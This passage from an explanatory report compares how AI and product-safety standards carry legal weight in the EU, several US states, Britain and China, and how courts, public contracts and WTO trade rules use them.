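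Since the Court's ruling, a patients' group can ask the Commission for EN 18286 and expect to see it, although the Court didn't abolish copyright in standards or order CEN to publish everything free of charge. The Court's reasoning applies much less strongly to a draft, which isn't yet part of EU law.

Defenders of the system reply that the committees' decisions are not final. The requirements in the Act remain binding, and a standard is only one way to meet them. A regulator can rebut the presumption of conformity. It can also act against a system that complies with the Act but still puts people at risk. Governments and the European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw its citation. If a requested standard doesn't adequately address fundamental rights, the Commission can decline to cite it and may be able to write common specifications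 in its place. Discrimination and data protection law apply throughout.

This reply is right about the law, so a weak standard can't legalise discrimination. It is less convincing about practice, because someone has to notice the problem and gather the evidence. In the hospital example, the hospital kept only 30 days of records, too few to reveal the difference. Most providers of Annex III systems also assess their own compliance, so a regulator might never look at the software unless somebody complained.

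Under the Act, anyone who believes a provider has broken the rules can complain to the national authority, which can demand the provider's documentation and test data. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents, although the Omnibus now requires them to go through that authority. None of these powers gives access to the standards committee's work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, followed the inquiry into how the Commission oversees the standards bodies. The Ombudsman can only make recommendations, so the Commission must decide whether to demand more openness from CEN and CENELEC while most of the AI standards are still unfinished.

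## How do other legal systems use these standards?

Outside the European Union, following a standard usually gives a company a weaker legal benefit than a presumption of conformity. The standard may support a limited defence, provide criteria for an audit, or help a court decide whether the company took reasonable care. Some governments write the technical requirements directly into law.

### A limited defence in Texas

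The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* bans a short list of practices, such as using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen. A company that breaks the act has a defence if it discovered the violation in one of four ways:

- someone who believed there was a violation told the company
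- the company found it by testing, including deliberate attacks on its own system
- the company found it by following a state agency's guidelines
- the company found it in an internal review, and it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework for managing AI risk

Only the last of these involves a framework. Suppose a branch manager at a Texas letting agency secretly sets its tenant-screening software to reject applicants from one country, and head office finds the setting in an internal review. To use the defence, the agency must show that the review uncovered the violation and that the agency was substantially complying with a recognised framework. If it had learned of the setting from a rejected applicant's complaint, it would not have needed a framework. Even perfect compliance with a framework would not by itself protect the agency if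 it had never discovered the setting.

The act doesn't list the recognised frameworks or define substantial compliance. ISO/IEC 42001 seems likely to qualify, since it is international and deals with AI risk, but a court could disagree.

The defence matters most for violations that can't be corrected, which carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each. For other violations, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix the problem, document the fix and change its policies. A company that does all this can't be sued under the act, whether or not it follows a framework. Only the attorney general can bring these cases, and the defence applies only to them, so a rejected tenant could still sue under federal housing law.

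### Colorado's repealed defence

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have given standards a larger role, but it will never take effect. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the act was due to start, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains. The act would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on companies that built or used high-risk AI. It also named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 in a defence for companies that found and corrected their own violations.

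ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

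For a lender that uses software to reject loan applications, the main question will therefore be whether it gave applicants the required information. A management standard can help the lender do this reliably, but it is much less useful as evidence than it would have been under a duty of reasonable care. A company that adopted ISO/IEC 42001 mainly for the 2024 defence cannot rely on that defence, because the law that provided it no longer exists.

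### What an Illinois auditor checks

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois is the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From January 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon, and hire an auditor every year.

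The act does not name a technical standard for the auditor to use. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer could arguably meet this requirement by explaining which standards it considered and why it adopted few of them.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on frameworks, which includes a duty to follow its own framework. Suppose developer A promises to pause a training run within 30 minutes of a severe alert. It has 40 such alerts in a year and pauses in time after 34 of them. The auditor would probably report the other six as deviations and decide whether A had substantially complied. Developer B promises only to pause within a day, and always does. The auditor would report no deviations by B on this point, even if B always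 took longer to pause than A.

Developers therefore have a reason to promise less, though they must publish a justification for any material change to the framework. The same rule can make a voluntary standard binding. If a developer commits to ISO/IEC 42001 in its framework, ignoring the standard could break the law. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

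Auditors must work in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are established rules for auditing financial statements. They cover matters such as evidence and independence, but not how to test whether a model could help to make a weapon, so AI auditors will have to develop much of their method themselves. The audit report must describe the method, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days, so outsiders should be able to compare auditors to some extent.

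The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The act also lets a developer follow a federal law or guidance document instead, if Illinois has designated it as equivalent. To qualify, the document must require independent audits, so voluntary guidance from NIST would not be enough.

### California regulates the auditors

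California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the first requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for recognising expert auditors, which the law calls independent verification organisations. It doesn't require any company to have an audit.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier version of the law, in which a state commission would have written two kinds of standard for these auditors to use, one for minimum legal compliance and another for more advanced safety. The final law drops the commission. The agency must consider existing standards when it writes its criteria, but each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods.

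Two recognised auditors could therefore test the same delivery robot differently. One might check that it stops on a dry path when its sensor goes dead, while the other checks that it stops in heavy rain when the sensor's reading freezes. A city choosing between robots with favourable reports from different auditors would first need to compare the tests. The law helps a little by requiring recognised auditors to summarise their standards and methods in a yearly report.

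The second law regulates who may audit compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on unregistered auditors can't sell or conduct such audits. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The policy analyst Justine Gluck told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards future audit requirements.

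### Vehicle rules that require a safe stop

Vehicle regulators make safe stopping a legal requirement rather than leaving it to voluntary standards. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that can drive themselves on motorways while a person remains available to take over. The car must prompt the driver to take over when it reaches its limits, and stop if the driver doesn't respond. The countries that apply the regulation, including EU members, Britain and Japan, approve a model before it goes on sale.

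The regulation also sets numbers. After asking, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it starts the stopping manoeuvre, and it should then slow down by no more than 4 m/s². At 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, a car that waits ten seconds and brakes at that limit travels:

27.8 × 10 + 27.8² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 375 m

The stop takes about 17 seconds. A car with a severe fault may not be able to keep driving safely for that long, so the regulation lets it start the manoeuvre at once.

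The maker also needs a safety management system that covers design, production and use. The regulation doesn't require conformity with ISO 26262 or ISO 21448, but the people who assess the car must be competent in both. A maker that uses another method has to explain it to these assessors, so makers have a strong practical reason to follow the two standards.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A vehicle that may prompt a person to take over must also be able to respond safely if nobody does. Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives, with the money and competence to meet that responsibility. Regulations will supply most of the technical detail. As of 2025, the government aimed to have the whole system working in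 the second half of 2027.

The British act also makes it a crime for such a company to withhold required safety information from the government or give it false information. Cruise's staff didn't mention to regulators that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Under the British rules, a company that did the same could be prosecuted as well as lose its permits.

### Mandatory standards in China

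In China, some standards are legally binding. The code GB marks a mandatory national standard and GB/T a recommended one. The Standardization Law prohibits making, importing or selling products that don't meet the applicable mandatory standards. Since January 2026, new vehicle models have had to meet mandatory standards for cybersecurity, software updates and the recording of automated driving data.

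China published another mandatory standard, on car doors, in February 2026. New models must have mechanical door releases from January 2027, and models that already have approval have longer to comply. The rule is meant to stop people being trapped when electronic latches fail in a fire. A European carmaker can usually depart from a harmonised standard if it can show that another design meets the law, but a carmaker in China would have to fit the mechanical release even if it had a more advanced electronic latch.

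A mandatory standard gives buyers and manufacturers certainty, and China publishes the text free of charge. But if the standard contains a mistake, every manufacturer must follow it until the government corrects it. This risk is greater for software that recognises pedestrians than for a door handle, because engineers still disagree about how to test such software.

### How courts use a standard

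A person injured by a delivery robot usually has to show that its maker didn't take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Suppose a robot stops at the kerb because its sensor is wet, then drives off by itself when the sensor dries and hits a child. If a published standard recommended keeping the robot stopped until a technician had reset it, the child's lawyers could use that as evidence that engineers knew of the danger and had a practical remedy. The maker could try to show that its own method was just as safe.

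Even if the maker followed every standard and none of them mentioned a reset, an American court could still find it negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed reports of a storm and lost their barges in it. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

The same judge, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

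*B* < *P* × *L*

If technician resets would cost the robot's maker $50,000 a year and prevent a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million injury, the expected loss they prevent is $100,000 a year. By this test the maker should pay for the resets, whatever the standards recommend. Courts rarely have such precise figures, but the formula shows why following a standard doesn't settle whether the maker did enough.

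Following official guidance can still be a strong defence. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), British knitting workers had lost some of their hearing in factories where the noise was below the limit in a government code of practice. The Supreme Court decided by three votes to two that ordinary employers could rely on the code until the late 1980s, but that two larger employers who knew more about the danger had to act sooner. A robotaxi company with millions of kilometres of its own incident data is more like those two employers than a small firm with only the standard to guide it.

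Judges sometimes exclude evidence that a product's maker followed a standard. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a $2.5 million award to a worker who had fallen through a scaffold. The trial judge had excluded evidence that the scaffold met industry and government standards, because the claim concerned whether the product was defective, not whether the maker had been careful.

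California's SB 813 takes a middle position. If a company's AI harms someone after an audit under a standard identified through the law, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law doesn't make a company liable just for failing to follow such a standard, but a court could still find it liable on other legal grounds.

### Standards in public contracts

A public buyer can make a voluntary standard binding without a new law. In the United States, under a 1995 act and a White House circular, A-119, federal agencies must use standards from private bodies rather than write their own, unless this would be unlawful or impractical. Under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which covers many larger purchases by the governments that have joined it, buyers should describe the performance they need and use international standards where these exist.

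Suppose a city wants to lease 50 delivery robots. A clause that reads "the robots shall conform to IEEE 7009 or an equivalent standard" allows suppliers that follow other standards but gives the city little to measure. The city could also require each robot to stop within two metres of detecting a sensor fault, require an independent laboratory to test this, and withhold a tenth of the price until the robots pass.

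If the robots take three metres to stop, the supplier has broken the contract, even if it was careful and nobody was hurt. This makes a contract claim easier to prove than a negligence claim, but usually only the city can bring one. A pedestrian injured by a robot would normally have to bring a separate claim.

The contract should also specify the edition of the standard. If IEEE revises IEEE 7009 halfway through a five-year lease, the parties need to know whether the supplier has to upgrade 50 robots and who pays.

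### The trade rule on international standards

A country that writes its own technical rules can make it harder for foreign companies to sell there. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade therefore requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. A regulation that follows an international standard for such an aim is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. China's mandatory standards count as technical regulations under this agreement, even though they are called standards.

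Peru used the rule successfully against the EU in 2002. The EU allowed only one species of fish to be sold as preserved sardines, while an international food standard accepted others if the label gave more detail, such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's appeal judges held that the country bringing the complaint must prove that the international standard would achieve the EU's aims, and that Peru had done so.

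The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO under this agreement in 2021. A country complaining that the EU should have relied on ISO/IEC 42001 would have to prove that the standard was a suitable way to protect people's safety and rights. That would be difficult because the standard lets each organisation decide which risks it accepts.

It is less certain whether IEEE 7009 counts as an international standard. The agreement refers to bodies open to all WTO members, and in a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the appeal judges rejected a scheme that countries could join only by invitation. Anyone can take part in IEEE's work, and the United States argues that openness and fair procedure matter more than the name of the publisher. But EU law on standards recognises only ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union as international bodies.

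The agreement covers products but not services, so it clearly applies to a delivery robot but less clearly to triage software that a hospital uses over the internet. Enforcement is also weak, because the WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 and a government that loses a dispute can often block the result by appealing.
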